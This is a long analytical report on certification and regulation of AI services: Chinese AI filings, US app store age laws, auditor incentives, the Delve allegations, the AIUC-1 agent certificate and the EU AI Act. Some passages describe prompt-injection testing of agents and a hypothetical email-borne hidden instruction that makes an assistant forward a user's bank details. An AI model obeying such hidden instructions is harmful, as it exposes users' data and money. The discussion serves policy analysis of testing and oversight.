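Neither CASA nor Microsoft's Section K sets a pass mark for a model's answers. The Chinese criteria do, so a regulator can write one, but what the test measures depends on who chooses the questions. The same method could measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or how reliably it suppresses criticism of the government.

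The provider may run the tests itself or hire an outside firm, and it writes its own questions within the standard's categories. The assessment is therefore partly a self-declaration. However, the provider must submit the evidence, and the authorities can inspect the service and demand an explanation of its training data before the state makes the decision.

### More than 100 apps in one day

Apple removed more than 100 apps offering ChatGPT-like services from its Chinese store on August 1, 2023, two weeks before China's new generative AI rules took effect (Shen, *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*).

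The removals included Chinese products as well as apps built on ChatGPT. One was Spark, which the Chinese company iFlyTek had launched with much publicity on June 29, according to 9to5Mac (2023). Another, ChatGAi Plus, had ranked ninth among paid iPhone apps in China.

Apple told developers that it was acting "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government", according to TechNode (2023). In a message to the maker of OpenCat, quoted by Gizmodo, Apple wrote that synthetic-media services needed permits, including a licence from the industry ministry, and that "based on our review" the app was associated with ChatGPT, which did not have the required permits.

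Apple therefore cited both a government order and its own judgement. The order was not public, so developers could not tell whether the government had named their app or Apple had decided that it fitted a description. No app could have completed the new generative AI filing by then, so a missing filing can't have been the reason. Apple relied at least partly on the older synthetic-media rules, and may also have acted early to avoid trouble when the new rules took effect.

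Apple's approach has since become more routine. In November 2026 it added a declarations page for Chinese generative AI apps, where developers can submit the paperwork in advance. This is better than finding out from a removal notice that a permit is missing.

### Checking the labels

Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required providers to label AI-generated content. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* describes two kinds of label. People can see or hear an explicit label, such as the letters "AI" on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. An implicit label is information stored in the file.

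The rules also require app stores, when they review an app, to ask the developer whether the app generates or synthesises content. If it does, the store must verify that the developer has the required labelling in place. Article 7 of the measures refers to checking the developer's materials on labelling, so a store could probably comply by examining documents, without using the app to test its labels.

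A reviewer who tested the app would notice a missing visible label in seconds, but would have to read the file's data to check the hidden one. Neither check would show whether pictures keep their labels outside the app. The measures also let a provider give a user an unlabelled copy on request, if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for six months.

The state also enforces the rules itself. In July 2026 the CAC said it had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI, according to Merits & Tree. That is about eleven times the number of services and apps that had filed or registered by February. The two figures may count different things, but they suggest that many AI products reach the public without going through the official process.

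### What Texas requires of a download

Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws called App Store Accountability Acts in 2025, and Alabama followed in February 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). The laws cover nearly every app the public can download, whatever its content.

The Texas law works like this:

1. The store verifies the customer's age by a "commercially reasonable" method and places the customer in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult.
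2. If the customer is a minor, a parent must approve each download and each purchase, including purchases inside an app. The store must first show the parent the app's age rating and explain how the app uses personal data.
3. The store tells the app which age group the customer is in and whether a parent has agreed. The developer may use this information only to comply with the law and must then delete it.
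4. The developer warns the store before making a significant change to the app, and the store asks the parent again.

Apple planned to comply with Texas's age verification law by putting Texas customers under 18 into Family Sharing groups, which link their accounts to a parent's (MacRumors, *Apple Details App Store Changes to Comply With Texas Age Verification Law*, 2025). It intended to start on January 1, 2026, but a court blocked the law just before then, and Apple began the age checks on June 4 (MacRumors, *Apple Bringing App Store Age Verification to Texas*, 2026).

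The four laws differ in timing and enforcement. The details come from the Future of Privacy Forum and the law firms' summaries *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), Loeb & Loeb's *Update on Utah App Store Law* (2026) and JD Supra's *Alabama Becomes the Fourth State to Enact An App Store Accountability Act*.

| State | Start | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | May 28, 2026, while an appeal continues | The attorney general enforces it, and individuals can sue under consumer law |
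| Alabama | January 1, 2027 | Covers existing accounts; the attorney general can write rules on how stores check ages |
| Utah | May 6, 2027 | Covers existing accounts and many pre-installed apps; only private lawsuits enforce it |
| Louisiana | July 1, 2027 | Also covers apps that a store supplies to connected devices; only the attorney general enforces it |

California's law, passed in October 2025, instead requires operating system companies to collect users' ages and pass an age signal to apps (Loeb & Loeb, 2026).

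The penalties are large for a small developer. Texas and Louisiana set them at $10,000 per violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Developers Worry About Compliance With Texas App Store Law*. If each download without proper consent counted as a violation, the penalties for 50 such downloads would total $500,000.

### What changes for a chatbot

None of these laws singles out AI, so the developer of a chatbot has the same duties as the developer of a torch app. The most important effect is probably that developers learn each user's age group. A company that says its chatbot is only for people over 13 can no longer claim not to know when the store tells it that a user is 11. This information may also trigger duties under the federal children's privacy law.

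The developer's duties then vary by state. Utah requires it to apply any safety features it has created for that age group, while Texas has no such rule, according to JD Supra. If a chatbot has a teenage mode that blocks romantic role play, its developer would have to turn that mode on for a 15-year-old in Utah but not in Texas. Utah's wording covers features the developer has already created, so a company that hasn't built a teenage mode doesn't seem to have to, and would have less to do than one that has.

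The duty to report significant changes could matter more for AI than for other software. In Texas a change counts if it "materially changes the functionality or user experience", which an appeals court has interpreted to mean a change that could influence a parent's decision. If a developer replaces its model with one that flirts more readily, a parent would want to know. But the developer decides whether to report the change, and the app looks no different to the store.

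Teenagers can also avoid the checks by opening a chatbot's website in a browser, since the laws cover app stores. This is a serious gap for AI assistants, most of which work about as well on the web. The laws will have more effect on products that people use mainly through an app.

### The Texas law in court

Students Engaged in Advancing Texas and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents app stores and developers, sued over the Texas law. On December 23, 2025, Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked the law for everyone. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, he compared it to making every bookshop check its customers' ages at the door. He applied strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, which requires the state to show that it has chosen the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.

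The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, let the law take effect on May 28, 2026, and gave its reasons a week later in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). The court treated an app listing as a commercial offer, even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. Courts review laws on commercial offers less strictly, so Texas needs to show only a "reasonable fit" between the law's aim and its method. The court also found it unlikely that the law was too vague, and thought the lower-court judge should at most have protected the groups that sued.

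The two courts mainly disagree about whether downloading an app is more like signing a contract or entering a bookshop. Requiring a parent's consent is ordinary for a contract, and Deseret News (2026) reports that Weiler, who sponsored Utah's law, defends it on this ground. But if a download is like entering a bookshop, the state is making a 17-year-old get a parent's permission to read a newspaper. Downloading an app resembles both, but the Texas law covers news apps as well as casino games, so this objection is hard to dismiss.

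The Fifth Circuit's order mentions AI only in a footnote, which quotes a brief by two campaign groups. The groups say that chatbots have encouraged children to harm themselves, often in apps that the stores present as safe for young teenagers.

The law professor Goldman, who opposes all online age checks, criticises the Fifth Circuit in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* for first lifting the block on the law without an opinion, which made the decision almost impossible to appeal. The CCIA went to the Supreme Court anyway and argued in its *Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026) that its members create and carry vast amounts of protected speech. On July 6 the justices declined to block the law (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). The lawsuits continue in the lower courts (Totenberg and Martin, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict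 minors' access to app stores*, 2026).

The Fifth Circuit heard the full appeal in August. Sellers (2026) writes in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* that the outcome may depend on how the law classifies app stores. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Utah avoided a court ruling on its law. The CCIA sued the state's attorney general in February 2026, and the legislature then took away the attorney general's power to enforce the law and left enforcement to private lawsuits. With no state official to sue, the CCIA dropped its case in April. A store or developer may now be unable to challenge the law until a parent sues.

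### How these rules compare with private certificates

Texas sets out its requirements in a statute, and China publishes pass marks for a model's answers. Private rules on AI are often vaguer. Google Play, for example, does not publish its limits for image apps. But Texas leaves some details to the industry. A developer is not liable for a wrong age rating if it applied "widely adopted industry standards" consistently and in good faith. Private rating systems, such as the one behind Apple's 18+ rule for romantic companions, may therefore affect what counts as compliance with the Texas law.

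China's regulator decides whether a service has completed its filing, and Apple only needs to see the result. Texas sets the rule but leaves individual decisions to companies. The store judges the customer's age, and the developer rates its own app. An adult whom Apple mistakes for a 16-year-old has to persuade Apple of the error, just as they would under a private rule.

The Texas lawsuits kept the law from taking effect for five months. Developers have no comparable way to suspend Google's new terms for AI agents while a judge considers whether they are fair. But being able to challenge a public rule helps only developers who can identify a government decision to dispute. The OpenCat developer had no official document to challenge, only Apple's notice.

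App stores have reason to remove more apps than the law requires, because keeping an unlawful app risks a penalty while removing a lawful one loses only a little commission. Card networks give banks the same incentive. The incentive for stores is strongest in China, where a store may be punished for hosting an unfiled app and a developer has little chance of proving that a removal was unnecessary. The American laws do not restrict adults who prove their age, but Utah and Louisiana let developers ask stores to block minors entirely. For a small chatbot company facing large penalties, blocking minors may be cheaper than handling age signals and building a safe version for teenagers. Texas reduces this pressure by protecting developers who assign age ratings in good faith. Private platforms could also protect developers who make honest mistakes, but they are not required to.

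## What the certificates examine and how far assessors can be trusted

China's pass marks for a model's answers are unusual. Most of the rules that companies enforce at chokepoints concern things that are easier to check:

| Rule | Subject of the check | Whom it reaches | Who pays | Sanction | Who can rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card security standard | Protection of card data | Businesses that take cards | The merchant | Charges passed on by the bank | The card networks' council |
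| LegitScript certificate | Licences, legal history, partners, website | Online medicine businesses | The applicant | No advertising | LegitScript and the ad platforms |
| Microsoft's supplier rule | Records and management of AI | Suppliers that provide or run AI for Microsoft | The supplier | No new orders | Microsoft |
| Google's CASA assessment | Data security | Apps that can handle restricted data on a server | The developer | Loss of access to the data | The App Defense Alliance and Google |
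| Google's terms for AI agents | Identity, permitted actions, data use | AI tools that use Workspace data | The developer | Restriction or suspension | Google |
| App store review | Banned content, consent screens, declarations | Apps in the store | The store | Rejection, removal, loss of account | Apple or Google |
| Card networks' content rules | Age, consent, banned content | Merchants, through their banks | The merchant and its bank | Charges, loss of card payments | Each card network |
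| China's AI filing | Training data and the model's answers | Most public chatbots | The provider | Removal from stores, state penalties | State agencies |
| Texas's app store law | Customers' ages and parents' consent | Stores and nearly all apps | Stores and developers | Up to $10,000 per violation | The legislature |

Only two of these rules involve sending requests to a model and judging its answers. China requires this for most public chatbots, though the provider may run the tests itself. Google Play does it for apps that might make sexual images of real people. Microsoft asks for error rates but lets the supplier measure them.

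A reviewer can look up whether a pharmacy has a licence, but it is harder to check whether a chatbot gives good advice about medicines, because that depends on the question, the wording and the patient. Someone who knows medicine has to mark the answers, and someone else has to decide how many bad answers in a thousand are too many.

### Who escapes

Some services don't need the access that certification controls. Grok reaches people through X and the web, so Apple and Google could have made it less convenient but couldn't have shut it down. Google has already built Gemini into Gmail, so it doesn't need to apply for access. A small chatbot on an ordinary website also avoids app review.

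People who run an openly downloadable model on their own computers escape almost all of these rules, because they need no app store or cloud host and pay nobody per image. The websites that distribute the model files are the last companies that can refuse them, and both Civitai and Tensor.Art restricted content under pressure from payment companies. But the sites can't recall files that people have already downloaded. Running a model at home takes some skill and a good computer, so the rules still stop many casual users, though they do little to stop determined ones.

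Large companies are often subject to the rules but can negotiate. Apple reportedly warned xAI in private before taking any action against Grok, and Target negotiated a settlement with Visa. For a few days Google let only its partners' agents send Gmail messages. The rules therefore apply in full to companies that need the channel and are too small to negotiate.

### Why a bad website might want a seal

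Companies that can't avoid certification usually pay for their own assessment. Economists have found that this arrangement gets mixed results at best in other industries.

TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seals on their registration and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it. It used data on about half a million of the most popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed downloads on separate virtual computers to look for spyware. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

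| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

A seal helps visitors identify trustworthy sites only if those sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was more common among untrustworthy sites. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites held it, against 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or email sign-up forms.

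Edelman's explanation is *adverse selection*, in which the people keenest to buy something are the ones the seller should worry about most. A dubious site gains much more from a seal than a famous shop does, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. Its members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 it certified in January 2006. This comparison is rough, because Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour.

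BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, checked its applicants more closely. Its members look better in the table, but only three of the 287 sites were bad, so the difference could be due to chance. The programme was slow, had issued only 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every successful one had to change something first. Those claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because TRUSTe judged privacy policies and SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and spyware. Maxmoolah.com, which held the seal, reserved the right in its policy to share users' email addresses, and one test address given to the site received 485 emails a week. A visitor who took the seal to mean "safe" would have been misled, even if TRUSTe had followed its own rules.

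Adverse selection should be weaker at a chokepoint, where certification is compulsory. TRUSTe's seal was voluntary, whereas every developer who wants to read Gmail data on a server needs CASA, whether honest or not. But making a certificate compulsory doesn't make the checks stricter. A developer who wants the certificate only to get past Google has no reason to prefer a demanding assessor.

### What happened when auditors' pay changed

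The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The safeguards were strong on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

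Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant no longer paid.
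- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors falsified them. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

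Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to file such a false reading. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better firms joining the scheme. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they realised that the regulator would now find out about it. The dirtiest plants cut the most.

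Plants under the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably never took all the samples. Auditors in the experiment received an average of 45,000 rupees per audit.

Because the experiment made all the changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. But a developer who needs a CASA letter picks a firm from an approved list and pays it, much as a Gujarati factory did before the changes. Microsoft's AI suppliers have even more choice, since they can use any qualified assessor. LegitScript's applicants also pay for their own review, but they often have no other certifier to turn to, which removes the temptation to shop around.

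Google could copy much of the Gujarat design without a new law by assigning the assessors, collecting the fees and paying the firms itself. Repeating one assessment in five at the $675 price that Temple expected to pay would add $135 to each developer's bill. That would be a burden on the smallest apps, but Google could afford to cover it.

### The allegations against Delve

The auditors in Gujarat were at least able to take samples, whereas Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, is accused of fabricating the evidence.

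Delve helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an accountancy firm gives its opinion on how a company protects customers' data, and certificates for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. In the March 2026 post *Delve*, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused the company of selling fake compliance. According to American Bazaar, the post alleged that Delve invented evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened, and wrote conclusions that auditors then rubber-stamped.

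The evidence included a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of confidential draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by a company in the same business, says that an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found conclusions already written in the drafts. It adds that customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of certificates, far less than established auditors charge. The low price proves little, since software can make an audit cheaper, but a conclusion written before the audit is much harder to explain. Delve later left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it.

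Delve denied the allegations and said that independent auditors issue the reports. If so, the auditors have to explain how they reached their opinions. Dissatisfied people wrote the post anonymously, and the drafts alone can't establish what an auditor did before signing the final version.

*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the legal consequences. Platforms could be at risk too, since an app could avoid a real inspection by submitting a worthless certificate to Google's CASA accelerator. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose rules govern SOC 2 reports, has issued guidance to help accountants who review one another's firms spot risks in SOC 2 work.

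### A certificate that tests AI agents

Even an honest SOC 2 report wouldn't show whether an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in an email. To fill this gap, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. Its more than 50 controls cover safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society.

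*AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a firm that sells this kind of testing, describes how the testing works. Automated tests run the agent through a library of more than 5,000 scenarios, including hidden instructions, attempts to extract data and attempts to make it misuse its tools. Human testers then try attacks that a script would miss, such as misleading the agent over several steps. AIUC expands the library every quarter. A certificate lasts 12 months, but the holder must pass technical tests every three months. AIUC publishes no procedure for a company that fails one of these tests, so it isn't clear how quickly its certificate would lapse.

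This is much closer to a test of behaviour than anything Microsoft or Google's assessors require. But even if an agent passed all 5,000 scenarios, and they were independent random samples of the attacks it would face, its true failure rate could still be about one in 1,700. The evidence is weaker than that in practice, because many of the scenarios are variations on the same attack and real attackers choose whichever method works.

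Zeltser also notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define an "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify, with which tools and data. A company could certify a cautious customer-service bot and advertise the certificate beside a riskier product. It can also meet some of the safety and society controls with documents alone. For example, CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a duty to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse.

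The bigger concern is whether the assessors are independent. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. The vendor chooses its auditor from the approved firms, the first of which was Schellman. According to Schellman, AIUC's own team also does the initial assessment of what an applicant lacks. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

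AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if certified agents cause losses. This is a better incentive than TRUSTe had, since a bad seal cost TRUSTe almost nothing. But Mindgard reports that a partner insurer issues the policies and pays the claims, while AIUC earns commission that may depend partly on losses. The incentive also covers only harms that lead to a claim, such as an agent refunding the wrong customers, and may miss subtler ones, such as an agent misleading its users.

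Companies are adopting the certificate anyway. KPMG lists the AI companies Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the holders, and has had one of its own agents certified. It is also joining the group of more than 250 security executives that helps shape the standard. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reports that BlackLine, an accounting software company, was certified in November. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets certified companies in its public security registry display the AIUC-1 mark.

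The AICPA has also teamed up with AIUC on a certification that they describe as a comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). As a professional body, the AICPA could give the scheme some of the outside authority it lacks, provided it can overrule AIUC when they disagree.

No app store, cloud host, ad network or card network appears to require AIUC-1. Microsoft contributed technical advice to the standard but doesn't require it of its suppliers. So far, companies have sought AIUC-1 because business customers ask for it or because they want to buy insurance. That leaves out most consumer apps, whose users rarely ask to see a certificate.

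### After the model changes

Zorz (2026) explains in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* that a certificate shows which version and configuration of a product an evaluator examined, and that buyers often wrongly take it as proof that the product is secure today. The problem is worse for AI, because a developer can replace the model overnight without changing anything the customer sees.

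If a shop's refund agent passes its tests in January and the developer switches to a newer model in February, only some of the tester's findings still apply. A $50 refund cap enforced by ordinary software works whichever model is running, and so do access controls, activity logs and the plan for handling a break-in. But the January results no longer show how often the agent falls for a false story or a hidden instruction, and only new tests can show whether the new model does better or worse.

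Quarterly tests only partly close this gap. If the developer updates the model every month, the certifier will never test two out of three versions. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions the audit covered and to see the latest quarterly test results, since the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

A platform could require a new test whenever the model changes, much as Google can when an app adds a restricted permission. Automated tests make this affordable because the certifier can rerun the same scenarios on the new version, whereas the engineers in Gujarat had to go back to the factory. The developer would need to know when the model changes, and it may not if it rents the model from another company.

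The rule would also need an exception for urgent repairs. A developer who discovers that strangers can make its agent forward private emails should fix the fault that day, even if the fix makes the certificate out of date. The platform could allow the repair at once and give the developer a week or two to pass the tests again.

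## What a refused company or a harmed user can do, compared with AI statutes

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system after certification must put it through the assessment again, unless the first assessment covered the planned change. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the rules as amended in July 2026.

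This *conformity assessment* checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on training data, accuracy and human oversight. For some systems, the assessor is a *notified body*, a certifier (usually a private firm) that an EU member state has approved and supervises. Like the assessors Google approves, a notified body charges the developer and then grants or refuses a certificate. But the law restricts its other business and requires it to explain a refusal.

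### Which developers may assess themselves

Under the Act, a system is high-risk because of its intended use or because it is a safety component of a product that is already covered by its own safety law.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance or recognising emotions | The developer if it has fully applied official standards, otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
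| Hiring, education, credit, essential services, policing, migration, courts | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells software for sifting job applications or scoring borrowers will check its own work and sign a declaration. Microsoft was stricter in 2025, requiring suppliers of credit-scoring models to hold an outside certificate. The European Commission can later require outside assessment for these uses if self-assessment proves weak and notified bodies, the Act's outside assessors, can handle the work.

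Self-assessment under the Act is still riskier for a developer than answering Apple's questionnaire, because a public authority can demand the evidence. Developers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover for most breaches. The limit is €35 million or 7% for banned uses of AI, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority or notified body. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore pay at most €60,000 for skipping its assessment, while a company with a turnover of €100 billion could pay up to €3 billion.

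Biometrics developers can avoid assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor, only if the official standards exist. The European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. If the others are still missing in December 2027, and the Commission has not written its own specifications instead, every new biometric system will need an outside assessment.

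### What the law demands of a notified body

A notified body must be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not do consultancy work that compromises its judgement, so it can't write a client's missing documents, a service one assessor of Microsoft's suppliers offers. It must normally carry liability insurance, and the state can fine it or withdraw the body's approval.

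It can also examine the training and test data, ask the developer for further tests, and run its own if those don't satisfy it. As a last resort it can demand access to the trained model. Neither CASA nor Microsoft's Section K gives private assessors that kind of access.

The Act leaves one of the problems from Gujarat in place, because the developer usually chooses and pays the notified body. But when police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority does the assessment. And under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, the Commission will assign the work to a notified body when a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model. The company still pays, but it presumably can't choose a lenient assessor.

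A biometrics certificate can last four years, compared with one year for a CASA letter. While the biometrics certificate is valid, the developer must report changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body audits the developer periodically.

### Rules that have not started

The high-risk rules do not bind developers yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the rules start can stay there without an assessment unless their design changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

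Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could agree that the delay fixed nothing, but would regret the extra 16 months in which a hiring tool needs no assessment.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are further along and became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now demand access to a model, test it, order changes and fine its developer. The unit that does the evaluations has 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

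### Two refused developers

Suppose a one-person company in Dublin makes an AI assistant that reads Gmail. Its CASA assessor finds a flaw and withholds the letter that Google requires. Suppose also that a company in Lisbon makes software that detects emotions in customers' voices, and in 2028 a notified body refuses to certify it.

| | Dublin: Gmail assistant | Lisbon: emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|
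| Reasons | Whatever the assessor or Google chooses to give | Detailed reasons, by law |
| Deadline for a decision | None | None in the Act |
| Appeal | To the assessor or Google | The Act requires an appeal procedure |
| Court | A contract claim, probably in California | National courts |
| Compensation | Little or nothing under Google's terms | Depends on national law |

The Lisbon company will get the better explanation. If the training data is at fault, the notified body must explain what is wrong with it, because the company has to retrain the system before it can apply again. The Dublin developer will probably also find out which checks its app failed, since it is the assessor's customer and needs to know what to fix. It has a weaker claim to an explanation if Google's own reviewers reject the app with a vague email.

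The right of appeal in Lisbon is limited. The provision, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 44* page, is a single sentence requiring that an appeal procedure exist. It doesn't specify who hears the appeal or set a time limit. The notified body will probably hear the first appeal itself, because the international standard for product certification requires certifiers to handle appeals, using people who took no part in the original decision. If that fails, the company can go to a national court, which could take years.

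The Lisbon company also cannot apply to several certifiers at once, because it must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. A body that refuses it must report the refusal to the authorities. But the Dublin developer could presumably take a repaired app to another firm on Google's list.

If the Dublin developer wants to sue Google, the contract favors Google. Google's general API terms let it end access for any reason and require disputes to be heard in Santa Clara County, California. They also cap its liability at the fees the developer paid in the previous six months. Most developers have paid nothing for Gmail access, so the cap is usually zero.

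Refusal does more damage to the Lisbon company, though, because it can't sell its product anywhere in the EU, whereas the Dublin developer can still serve people who use Outlook. A legal ban reaches further than a private one, which is a good reason for the law to offer more protection.

Private certification and AI statutes differ most clearly in how they protect a company after its product has launched. Before a European authority orders an AI system off the market, it must normally state the exact grounds and give the company at least ten working days to respond, whereas Google can cut off an AI agent immediately over a suspected breach of Google's data rules.

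### A user harmed by a certified service

Suppose the Dublin app passes on its second attempt. A stranger then hides an instruction in an email, the assistant forwards a user's bank details, and the user loses €4,000.

His best claim is probably against the developer under European data protection law, which allows compensation for harm caused by inadequate security. He would have to prove that the security was inadequate, and a one-person company may have no money. Google can rely on its terms. The assessor has no contract with him and may never have tested whether the assistant obeys hidden instructions. The AI Act won't help him much either, since a mail assistant isn't normally high-risk. Anyone can complain to an authority about a breach of the Act, but a complaint doesn't lead to compensation.

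A user who was physically injured would be in a stronger position than one whose money was stolen. New EU product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. A patient harmed by a dangerous dose that an AI-run clinic recommended could use these rules, but they don't cover stolen money.

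The case of Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received breast implants in 2008, raised the question of whether a victim can also sue the certifier. The French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse, had filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system and made eight announced visits to the factory in ten years. It never inspected the implants or the business records, which would have shown what silicone the company was buying. The manufacturer went bankrupt, so Schmitt sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000.

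In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but must act if it has evidence that something is wrong. The court accepted that the rules existed partly to protect patients, but left it to national law whether a patient can claim damages from a notified body that fails in its duties. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason for suspicion.

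That gave certifiers an incentive to look at less, since they would then have less evidence to act on. But in 2020 the same German court accepted in another case over these implants that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. A woman's chances of winning against TÜV Rheinland have therefore depended on where and when she sued.

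The AI Act doesn't settle the issue of damages, so a person misidentified by a certified face recognition system would probably face the same uncertainty. The EU tightened its medical device rules after the scandal, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers. The AI Act provides for periodic audits of biometrics developers but doesn't require them to be unannounced.

American courts have sometimes held certifiers to account too. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. Her claim depended on her having relied on the seal. A Gmail user can't easily make the same argument about a CASA letter, because the assessor writes it for Google and most users never hear of it.

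A regulator can also take action against a certifier. In 2014 TRUSTe, the company behind the privacy seals in Edelman's study, paid $200,000 to settle a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC said the company had told the public it rechecked its members every year but had skipped the recheck more than 1,000 times.

The Act may do more for people who were never customers. Since December 2, 2026 it has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers apps intended for this purpose, and other systems if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the developer has no reasonable safeguards. Most of the face-swap apps that researchers tested earlier in the year could make such images, so many developers had to change them. A woman whose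 colleague uses an app to undress her in a photograph can now complain to a national authority, even though she has no contract with the app's developer or the store. The fine can reach 7% of turnover, but it goes to the state.

### What American state laws allow

No American state requires a general licence to offer an AI model, so a developer can't be refused one. A developer usually deals with the state only when an attorney general brings a case, and the state must then persuade a court before it can collect a contested penalty. Genesco, by contrast, lost its $13 million before it sued.

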